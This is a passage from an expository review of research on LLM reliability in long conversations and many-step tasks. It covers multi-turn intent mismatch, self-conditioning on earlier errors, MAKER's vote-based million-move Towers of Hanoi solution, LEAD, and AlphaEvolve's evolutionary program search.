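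The drop from 91.7% to 55.4% suggests that newer models still have the problem that Laban and colleagues found, but its size varies greatly by task. On Python functions, GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell only from 96% to 93%. On database queries, five of the eight models solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 tasks, although they range from small open models to Claude Sonnet 5. Such different models are unlikely to get confused equally often, so something in the tasks or the scoring probably accounts for part of that drop. Chen and colleagues also graded only the final reply, whereas the original experiment counted the best one.

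### A failure to understand the user

Laban and colleagues describe the problem mainly as unreliability. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the model can do the task perfectly well but misjudges what the user wants. They divide the chance of a response R, given a conversation C, into two parts:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

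The sum runs over every intention I that the user might have. P(I | C) is the probability that the model infers that intention from the conversation, and P(R | I) is the probability that it gives the response once the intention is clear. Liu and colleagues argue that P(R | I) stays about the same in a long conversation, while P(I | C) falls because people say what they want in fragments. The model fills the gaps with what an average user would mean. In their view, larger models and better training can't fix this, because the conversation lacks the necessary information.

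To test the idea, they added a separate model call, the mediator, which reads the whole conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. The model that does the task receives only the rewritten request. This raised GPT-5.2's average on four of the original tasks from 48.5% to 72.6%, compared with 92.7% when it was given the full instruction. GPT-4o-mini rose from 53.6% to 73.9%. Giving GPT-4o-mini a summary of the conversation or a system for retrieving remembered facts raised its score by no more than 3 points.

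The mediator's success fits both explanations. It follows rules that another model derived from a few failed conversations, including a rule to use only what the user said and ignore the assistant's replies. The rewritten request therefore both clarifies the user's intention and removes the assistant's early guesses, which Laban and colleagues blame.

The claim about missing information doesn't fit this experiment, because the user has revealed everything by the last turn, and models do well when the same pieces arrive in one prompt. They often fail to work out which statements still apply, as with the rejected pay rise. That part of the argument is correct, but it doesn't show that training can't help.

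Liu and colleagues also object that the simulated users are too passive. A real person who read about Andrew's chocolate croissant would probably reply that there wasn't one. The simulated user supplies the next fact instead, and the model may take the lack of protest as agreement. The instructions for the simulated user support the objection. The version that Chen and colleagues adapted from the original describes the user as "inherently lazy" and says not to be proactive.

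The objection is reasonable, but correcting the model doesn't always fix the problem. When Laban and colleagues restated all the pieces at the end, they also told the model that its previous answers were wrong, and GPT-4o still did much worse than with a single prompt. That correction came late and didn't identify the mistake. In none of these experiments did a user object to a wrong assumption as soon as it appeared, which might work considerably better. But Laban and colleagues think real conversations may go worse than simulated ones, because real users can be unclear, misunderstand terms or never give all the details.

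### Training models for conversations

Telling a model to wait until it has enough information can help or hurt, depending on the model. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) tested this on the split maths problems with five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. A rule in the prompt raised Phi-4's score from 61.2% to 67.9% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 44.7% to 31.3%. Scores were mostly lower still when a separate model call decided whether there was enough information to answer.

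They then trained the models in two stages. In the first, a model learned from example conversations to wait or ask for a missing detail until it had all the information it needed to answer. This stage alone raised Llama-3.1-8B to 55.6%, which supports the idea that premature answers cause some of the failures.

The second stage used the model as its own teacher. The model already did well when it received all the pieces in a single prompt, so one copy received them that way, while a second copy received them one at a time, with its own replies in between. At each token of the final answer, training pushed the second copy's probabilities towards the first's. The model therefore learned to answer after a conversation as it would have answered a complete prompt.

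| Model | Split, before training | Split, after training | All pieces in one prompt, before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.2% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% | 71.7% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.9% | 78.7% | 85.0% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 54.4% | 77.1% | 82.2% |
| Phi-4-14B | 61.2% | 82.4% | 89.4% |

Training closed 75% to 100% of the gap, but it lowered the smallest model's score with all the pieces in one prompt from 60.2% to 52.6%. The other models kept most of their ability. They also used 17% to 33% fewer tokens per conversation because they no longer wrote long guesses.

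The simulated users in this test were cooperative, so the researchers tried a version in which the user gave wrong values and corrected them later. The trained Llama-3.1-8B got 69.5% right, compared with 71.0% on the same 20 problems without the corrections.

Two other groups trained models on conversations where the user changes their mind. Tack and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the changing version of GSM8K. After fewer than 50 training steps, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 64% to 76%, and its score on single prompts did not fall. Chen and colleagues used a self-teaching method like that of Chen, Wu and Leskovec, but gave the teaching copy the task as it stood after the user accepted or rejected a change. Average accuracy across four models and all of the study's conversation types rose from 40.3% to 51.1%.

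These gains contradict the claim that training cannot close the gap, at least for small models. None of the three groups trained a frontier model. Only Chen, Wu and Leskovec came close to single-prompt performance, and they did so on conversations in which the user merely adds details.

### Starting again with everything in one message

When a conversation goes wrong, users can avoid much of the problem by opening a new one and giving all the requirements in a single message, as Laban and colleagues recommend. To save retyping, users can ask the model in the old conversation to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into the new one.

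There is good evidence for starting a new conversation. Models given all the pieces in one prompt kept 95.1% of their performance, and GPT-4o did far better that way than when the same list came at the end of an old conversation. The evidence for letting a model write the list is weaker. Liu and colleagues' mediator does essentially this, and with it, GPT-5.2 still scored 20 points lower than with the original instruction. A model's summary can leave out a requirement or include one of the model's guesses, so it is worth checking before use.

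The new message should also leave out anything the user has dropped. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a complete request in one message led to a correct answer 91.7% of the time. This fell to 84.2% when the same message also included a change that was then rejected.

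## One small step repeated thousands of times

In the conversations above, the model had to piece together what the user wanted. In other loops, the task is clear and every step is easy, but there are hundreds or thousands of steps. Two experiments from late 2025 got opposite results on such tasks. In one, models that rarely made a mistake on any one step soon lost track of a simple sum. In the other, a small model made over a million correct moves in a puzzle, because the harness had it work out one move at a time and chose each move by vote.

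### Keeping a running total

An agent that compares flights needs a plan, such as checking each flight's times, baggage allowance and price, and then has to carry it out. Sinha, Arun and colleagues wanted to measure only the execution in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), so they supplied the plan and all the facts.

The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the harness sends one or more of the words. The model looks up their numbers, adds them to a total that starts at zero, and replies with the new total. In one example, the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), so the total is 57. The next two are "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), which bring it to −39.

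The researchers tested seven open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, with one word per turn and no written reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first total right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs.

The models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding them when they didn't have to keep a running total. When the harness gave them the numbers and they only had to keep the total, their accuracy fell slowly. It fell much faster when they had to do all three at once.

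### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before. It gets two steps right with probability p², and H steps with probability p^H. To find how long a task can be before the chance of a perfect run drops to some level s, set p^H = s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha and colleagues call H the horizon length and usually set s to 0.5.

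| Accuracy per step | Steps with a 50% chance of no mistake | Steps with a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

When p is close to 1, H is roughly ln(s) / (p − 1), so halving the error rate doubles the length of the tasks a model can complete. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.5% raises the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 138, even though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps. That appearance is the illusion in the paper's title. The research group METR had found that the length of software tasks that leading models could complete half the time was doubling about every seven months. Under the formula, smaller and smaller gains in accuracy per step can sustain that pace.

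The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects a mistake. The experiment contradicts the first assumption. With a constant accuracy of 99%, Qwen3-32B would have reached 69 turns before half its runs contained an error. A horizon of 15 corresponds to a constant accuracy of only about 95.5%. Part of the gap arises because the first step only adds a number to zero, which takes no arithmetic. But accuracy also kept falling in later turns, although Sinha and colleagues gave credit whenever the model correctly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

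The third assumption makes the formula too pessimistic for many real tasks. A coding agent that breaks something may notice when a test fails and fix its mistake.

### Longer transcripts and earlier mistakes

Accuracy might fall because the transcript gets longer, or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. Both happen in an ordinary run, so Sinha and colleagues separated them by replacing the model's earlier answers with their own, in the same format, and choosing what share would be wrong. Then they measured how often the model answered correctly at turn 100.

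Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the whole history was correct, so earlier mistakes can't have caused that decline. Accuracy dropped further as the researchers raised the share of wrong answers in the history. Length can't explain this further drop, because the number of turns stayed the same.

The second effect is self-conditioning, in which a model makes more errors when its transcript contains its own earlier errors. This resembles the way small models repeat a failed tool call. Sinha and colleagues suggest self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt.

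Self-conditioning can't explain a model's first mistake, because the history contains no mistakes until then. The horizon length counts only perfect runs, so it doesn't measure self-conditioning. The effect matters in loops that continue after an error, where one mistake makes recovery less likely.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found both effects in a similar experiment on long written answers. Errors placed in a model's earlier text made its later statements less accurate, and so did more text with the same share of errors. The correctness of the earlier text as a whole had about twice the effect of the correctness of the ten most recent statements, so hiding only the latest mistakes may not be enough.

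The evidence from agents is weaker. Sinha and colleagues reviewed other researchers' notes on failed runs and judged that 48% of failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA, a test for general assistants, resembled self-conditioning. But an agent may repeat a mistake for other reasons, and nobody altered the histories of these runs to test whether self-conditioning was the cause.

### Larger models, reasoning and shorter histories

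Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even though the task requires no extra knowledge. When the history contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost always right at turn 100. Greater size therefore largely solved the problem of length, at least for 100 turns of this task. It did not solve self-conditioning, since these models also got worse as the researchers added errors to the history.

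Qwen3's thinking mode prevented self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more errors when its earlier answers contain errors. With thinking turned on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained the model to get answers right instead of continuing a pattern. Another is that the harness removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. Gemma3 models that were prompted to think step by step, with their old reasoning left in the transcript, still self-conditioned. They differ from the Qwen3 models in both respects, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

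The protection may not extend to harder problems. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the prompt lowered performance by 10–20%. The new errors often had the same structure as the old ones. Neither external feedback nor a successful check by the model itself removed the effect. A failed attempt at a reasoning problem gives the model more to follow than a wrong total does, because it contains a whole line of argument.

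A harness can also hide old mistakes by sending only the most recent turns. This helped Gemma3-12B, which kept going longer the fewer turns it received. Sending fewer turns also shortens the prompt, so the gain may come from the shorter prompt or from hiding mistakes. The method suits a running total because the model needs only the last total, the next word and the dictionary. It would fail on a task where the model needs a fact from turn 3 at turn 90.

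For such tasks, *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) proposes using summaries to keep the context short. It starts from the hypothesis that a model's own earlier output can lower its accuracy even when irrelevant to the current problem. The same model with a short context can then act as a teacher, so training needs no outside supervision.

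Having the model recheck its total at every turn worked less well. It helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

### How many steps in one reply

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could handle in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could handle no more than six. Reasoning models handled far more. The last column gives the constant error rate that would produce the same result, calculated from the horizon formula with s = 0.8.

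| Model (2025) | Words added in one turn | Equivalent error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

All four models are now well behind the best current ones. More recent tests use different tasks, so their step counts can't be compared with these, but scores still fall as the number of steps grows. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for 3D scenes in which one event sets off the next. On one task, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 (the latter working in Claude Code) scored roughly a fifth as high at 13 steps as on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra declined much less in OpenAI's Codex tool, so the harness affects the horizon too.

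*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) reports that leading models still struggle with long command-line tasks but are improving. In the first 40 steps of long runs, 28% of GPT-6 Astra's commands repeated an earlier one, compared with 50% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

How a model tracks its progress also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested Qwen3 models of the same sizes as Sinha and colleagues did, but with a counter that only goes up by one. The model wrote down the counter at each step and read it back at the next, and the count stayed accurate where the running total had failed.

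*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a much harder calculation. A model computed MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a piece of data, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. The researchers made this reliable by taking a vote on each basic operation. They present the result as evidence that compounding errors don't put a hard limit on long tasks.

### One call for every move

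The most extreme use of voting came in November 2025, on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum. Earlier that year, researchers at Apple had reported that reasoning models solved small versions but failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves.

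Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call for each move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a known procedure:

- If the previous move did not involve disk 1, the smallest, move disk 1 to the next peg in a fixed order.
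- If it did, make the only legal move that doesn't involve disk 1.

At move 950,202, for example, the prompt showed that disk 2 had just moved and that disk 1 was on top of peg 0. The model output a move of disk 1 to peg 1, along with the resulting position. The harness put that move and position into the next prompt and dropped everything else.

Unlike a prompt built by the update rule, MAKER's prompt stays about the same length from the first move to the last and contains almost nothing for the model to self-condition on. In tests on sampled moves, accuracy stayed stable as the number of disks grew.

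### Voting until one answer leads

Short prompts alone would not have been enough, because even a model with 99.99% accuracy would make about 100 mistakes in a million moves, and MAKER has no way to undo one. The harness therefore samples several answers for every move and accepts the first to get k votes ahead of every other.

To see how much this helps, suppose there are only two possible answers, a right one with probability p and a wrong one with probability 1 − p. If the right answer wins when the wrong one has n votes, the right answer has n + k votes. A given sequence of these votes has probability p^(n+k) × (1 − p)^n. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and this has probability p^n × (1 − p)^(n+k).

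The first sequence is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. The ratio is the same whatever n is, so the right answer is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely to win overall. Since one of the two must eventually win,

chance that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

With p = 0.99, increasing the required lead by one vote makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely. The chance of a perfect run is the chance of one correct decision, given by the formula, raised to the power of 1,048,575.

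| Required lead (k) | Chance of a wrong decision | Expected wrong decisions in the puzzle | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Raising the required lead, k, from 3 to 4 votes nearly triples the chance of success but adds only about one vote per move. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total number of votes grows in proportion to s × ln(s), only slightly faster than the number of steps.

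This works only if each call covers very few moves. If a call returned m moves, the harness would count two answers as the same only if every move matched. The cost would then include a factor of 1 / p^(m−1). With p = 0.99, that factor is 2.7 for blocks of 100 moves and about 23,000 for blocks of 1,000.

### The run with 20 disks

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated each model's error rate from a sample of moves and used it to project the cost. Small models without special training in reasoning were the best value. The team chose GPT-4.1-mini, which made mistakes on the order of one move in 1,000. They aimed for a 95% chance of a perfect run, and k = 3 was enough to reach it. With an error rate of exactly one in 1,000, the formula gives a 99.9% chance.

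A lead of three requires at least three answers per move, so the run needed more than 3.1 million responses. The researchers estimated that a reasoning model would have cost thousands of dollars more, even if it never made a mistake, because each call is more expensive. They projected an even lower cost for gpt-oss-20b, but found the service that hosted it less dependable.

The system made every move correctly. Most moves needed only three votes, and the number still undecided then fell exponentially with each further round.

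The harness also discarded suspicious responses before counting votes, a step called red-flagging. It rejected any response that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, then sampled a new one. At move 539,011, one response wrongly assumed that disk 2 could move out from under disk 1, which seemed to allow three legal moves when under the procedure there should have been only one. The model kept going over the problem ("Wait, maybe the stacks are not as we think") until it hit a limit of 2,048 tokens.

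Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. They were too rare to change the average error rate much, but they tended to occur on the same moves. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two moves in the whole puzzle. This happened on far more moves when the harness accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, and on fewer when it discarded both kinds.

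### A move that took 18 votes

Voting depends on errors being different each time. In a preliminary test, GPT-4.1-mini answered the same 10,000 random moves twice and never got the same move wrong twice. But in the full run, the same error kept recurring on one move, number 10,241, and the harness needed 18 votes to decide.

The position listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top. Peg 1 held only disk 13, and peg 2 had disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 at the top. The correct move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In some responses, the model read the list for peg 2 backwards, took disk 14 to be on top and moved disk 13 onto it. In the samples that Meyerson and colleagues show, two of these responses gave the same wrong move but different resulting positions, so the harness counted them as separate answers and split the votes for the wrong move.

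The researchers drew more samples after the decision and confirmed that the correct answer's lead kept growing. They can't explain why this move was so much harder than others. They suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models to make errors less alike.

### What the puzzle supplied in advance

MAKER received a complete procedure for solving the puzzle, already divided into steps. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), Cognizant's own account of the work, describes this as executing a known plan and leaves planning for later research. Because the solution was known, the researchers could also check sampled answers against it, which made it easy to measure the error rate and choose k. A company processing a million insurance claims wouldn't have the right answers in advance, although it could check a sample by hand.

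Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the Towers of Hanoi in a few lines of code. They chose the puzzle to test reliability, and it demonstrates error correction better than it models office work. In a smaller experiment, the system also had to work out how to split up a multiplication problem. It proposed several ways, voted on them and solved the parts. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

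Dividing a task into smaller calls is not enough by itself to ensure that a model completes it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Towers of Hanoi a few moves at a time, with each prompt starting from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

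Voting explains only part of the difference from MAKER. With an error rate of one in 1,000 moves, a model would solve the 255-move eight-disk puzzle 77% of the time without voting. Gemini's accuracy per move must have been lower, even though it was a much stronger model. MAKER's prompt, which reduces each move to a simple rule, probably accounts for much of its success.

### When the same step always goes wrong

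In the Towers of Hanoi, nearly all moves are about equally easy. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) used a puzzle in which some moves are harder than others. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers face each other in a row with one empty cell between them, and the two colours have to swap sides. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 with 13 checkers of each colour. As in MAKER, the prompt contained a strategy, and each call produced one move and the resulting position.

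Most moves had error rates close to zero, but a few went wrong more than half the time. When the models made an error, they had usually picked the right move but miscounted when they wrote out the new row. OpenAI's o4-mini tended to drop a red checker from a long block of red ones, while GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one.

Voting makes the result worse on a step where one wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and a single wrong answer has the other 60%, the formula gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning with k = 3 and less than 2% with k = 10. An average error rate hides such a step. A 195-move puzzle with one such step and no other errors has an average accuracy of 99.7%. If every step had that accuracy, voting with k = 3 would make a perfect run almost certain, but the one bad step lowers the chance to 23%.

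These errors are permanent because each call is isolated. A call that receives a row with a checker missing can't compare it with an earlier position, so it continues from the wrong position. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

### Looking a few moves ahead

The paper's remedy gives the model slightly more context when it seems to need it. The harness first samples the next move several times and accepts the answer if all the samples agree. If they don't, the model writes out eight moves in a row, starting once from the current position and once from the position before it. The harness discards any sequence that contradicts the move already made. Each remaining sequence counts as one vote for the next move, and voting continues until one move leads by three votes.

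A step that is hard on its own may be easy as part of a sequence. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got one move right only half the time when its sequence started with that move, but every time when the sequence started two moves earlier. Self-conditioning can help the model here, since a correct first move made the rest of a sequence more accurate.

The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, mostly over 50 runs. Voting required a lead of three.

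| Model | Checkers of each colour | Moves | One answer per move | Voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 14 | 224 | 0 | 100 | 84 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 16 | 288 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

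With voting, GPT-5.2 solved none of the 255-move puzzles but 96% of the 288-move ones. Length and average accuracy alone can't explain this result, because it depends on whether a puzzle contains a step the model consistently gets wrong. The hard steps differed between models, so a vote among different models might avoid some of these errors.

LEAD uses many more tokens than the simpler methods. With 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini used about 460,000 tokens per puzzle with one answer per move, 1.5 million with voting and 7 million with LEAD. LEAD can also fail if all the first answers make the same mistake. To prevent this in the largest puzzles for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3, Pushkin and Abbé drew 70 first answers per move, instead of as many as there were checkers of each colour. They expected almost no successes in those puzzles without the extra answers.

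Pushkin and Abbé's voting test left out red-flagging, a part of MAKER that might have helped. MAKER's harness rejected any position that didn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. A similar check for Checkers Jumping would count the checkers and reject any row with one too many or too few, which was the main error in the examples they examined. Pushkin and Abbé doubted that red-flagging could catch errors a model makes consistently, but a program can catch a miscount however often the model repeats it. They suggest giving each checker its own number, so that the model no longer has to copy long rows of identical letters.

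## AlphaEvolve, which feeds scored programs back into new prompts

MAKER and LEAD followed a known procedure, so the loop only had to avoid mistakes. For many problems, nobody knows the best answer, but a program can measure how good any given answer is. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system for such problems. The system keeps a database of scored programs and builds each prompt from a few of them, instead of continuing one growing conversation.

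### One cycle

The user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and an evaluation function. This is ordinary code that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores, where higher is better. The user also marks which parts of the program AlphaEvolve may change. Each cycle then has five steps:

1. The harness picks a parent program from the database, plus a few others as inspiration.
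2. It puts them in a prompt with their scores, any background the user has supplied and instructions for proposing a change.
3. A model replies with a change, usually as lines to find in the parent and lines to put in their place.
4. The harness applies the change, then runs and scores the new program.
5. It adds the new program and its scores to the database, where programs compete for a place in later prompts.

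AlphaEvolve runs many cycles at once. The 2025 version used Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many ideas and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro to generate occasional better ones. The evaluator can save computing time by starting with easy tests and dropping any program that does badly on them.

Unlike in an ordinary agent loop, a failed attempt may never appear in a later prompt, so the model should be less likely to copy its own mistakes.

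### Three packing programs

Suppose the task is to pack items of sizes 4, 7, 5, 3, 6 and 5 into as few boxes of size 10 as possible. The sizes add up to 30, so the score can be 30 divided by the total size of the boxes. In this imaginary example, the database contains three programs:

| Program | Method | Boxes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gives every item its own box | 4 / 7 / 5 / 3 / 6 / 5 | 50% |
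| B | Uses the newest box if the item fits, otherwise opens another | 4 / 7 / 5+3 / 6 / 5 | 60% |
| C | Uses the first box with enough room, otherwise opens another | 4+5 / 7+3 / 6 / 5 | 75% |

The harness picks C as the parent and B as the inspiration. In the format that Novikov and colleagues show, the next prompt would contain:

- an instruction to improve the code, with a description of the packing task
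- B's code and its score of 60%, under a heading for earlier programs that did well
- C's code and its score of 75%, under a heading for the current program
- the rules for writing a find-and-replace change
- a request for a new idea to improve C

Program A is not in this prompt but could appear in a later one. The model might reply that program C should place large items first, and it might replace `for item in items:` with `for item in sorted(items, reverse=True):`. The new program packs 7+3, 6+4 and 5+5, which scores 100%, and the harness stores it. A real evaluator would use many sets of items, so that a program couldn't succeed by working well on only these six numbers.

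### Keeping different ideas alive

If the harness always chose the program with the highest score, the database would fill with near copies of it, and the search could get stuck on an idea with no room for improvement. AlphaEvolve draws on two older methods to prevent this. In an island model, several populations evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. MAP-Elites sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best of each kind, so a weaker program can survive if it is different enough. Novikov and colleagues do not publish the exact rules AlphaEvolve uses.

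The idea of feeding scored programs back to a language model came from FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes its prompts. Each contained two versions of a function from the same island (a separately evolved group of programs), with the lower-scoring one first, followed by the name of a third version for the model to write, so the model only had to continue a series that was getting better. From time to time, the harness cleared the worse half of the islands and restarted each with a top program from a surviving island.

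FunSearch found a cap set, a set of points with no three in a line, that had 512 points on an eight-dimensional grid where each coordinate can be 0, 1 or 2 and lines wrap around the edges. It was larger than any previously known cap set in eight dimensions. FunSearch evolved one short function at a time and drew about a million samples from its model. AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files and needs only thousands of samples.

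### Matrices, spheres and data centres

Multiplying two 4×4 matrices by the school method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and works for complex numbers. It was the first improvement in 56 years among methods for ordinary arithmetic that can be applied repeatedly to larger matrices.

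AlphaEvolve improved a standard numerical optimiser through 15 changes, until the optimiser could find the 48 multiplications. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and scored it on the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. It also rounded the results to whole or half numbers, so that only exact methods counted. The same approach beat the best known method for 14 matrix sizes.

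Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and improved it on about 20%. One problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 to 593.

On many of these problems, the evolved programs were again search methods. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far. One slow call to the model could therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates.

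Google uses several of the programs in its own systems:

| Task | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average |
| Dividing up matrix multiplications when training Gemini | 23% faster on average, which cuts total training time by 1% |

AlphaEvolve also made FlashAttention, a central calculation in running language models, 32% faster for one important set-up.

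Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems in a larger study, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved the best known result on 23 and matched it on 36, so it fell short on the other eight. Setting up a problem took at most a few hours on average. Expert advice in the prompt almost always helped. On one problem, telling AlphaEvolve that a much better construction existed was enough for it to find it.

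Later uses of AlphaEvolve went beyond mathematics. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system helped a model for managing power grids find workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14%, and cut unnecessary writing to storage in Google's Spanner database by 20%. Google Cloud offered AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025 and made it generally available in July 2026, according to an updated announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

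### What the evolution adds

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to test whether each was useful. In the version without evolution, every prompt contained the same starting program, so the model never received its later programs or their scores. Another version left out the background on the problem. Both versions did clearly worse than the full system on matrix multiplication and on the sphere problem, averaged over three runs. The researchers published these results only as curves. They did not test a version that returned the programs but hid the scores, so it is unclear how much the scores themselves help the model.

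*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source successor to AlphaEvolve, with two simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, giving each method $20 per problem. Independent sampling, in which the model writes every program without seeing earlier ones, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second method showed the model some earlier programs that had run successfully, chosen at random regardless of score, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. Selecting programs by score may therefore matter less than it seems, although the researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem.

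How people set up the problem mattered more than which method they used. For one inequality, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods reached the same figure. When Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem to allow a wider range of solutions, all three reached 0.3482.

Researchers often give each method the same number of programs, which can also make evolution look better than it is. An evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs, so it is longer. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) analysed 600 runs of three evolutionary systems with GPT-5 mini. Each evolved program used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, about six times as many as an independent sample. The table gives evolution's lead over independent sampling, as a range across the three systems.

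| Task | Same number of programs | Same number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 31% to 33% | 23% to 28% |
| Sending data between clouds | 2% to 6% | −1% to 5% |
| Packing circles | 2% to 4% | 1% to 4% |
| Scheduling transactions | 3% to 4% | 2% to 4% |
| Serving language models | 0% | 0% |

The Heilbronn problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Editing a good program kept producing better ones on this task, but a fresh attempt was almost as good on the others. Results from evolution were still improving when the comparison ended, while those from sampling had nearly levelled off, so longer runs might favour evolution.

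Which system is best also depends on the number of runs. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) found that on one task, the system that looked worst with a single run was the best with forty.

Evolution had a clearer advantage in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), where the programs divide up a mobile network's capacity. With 64 proposals per method, evolution kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first few draws. But the comparison matched the number of programs and did not match the number of tokens. Overall, independent sampling is a good first thing to try, and evolution is most likely to justify the extra computation where many small improvements can build on one another.

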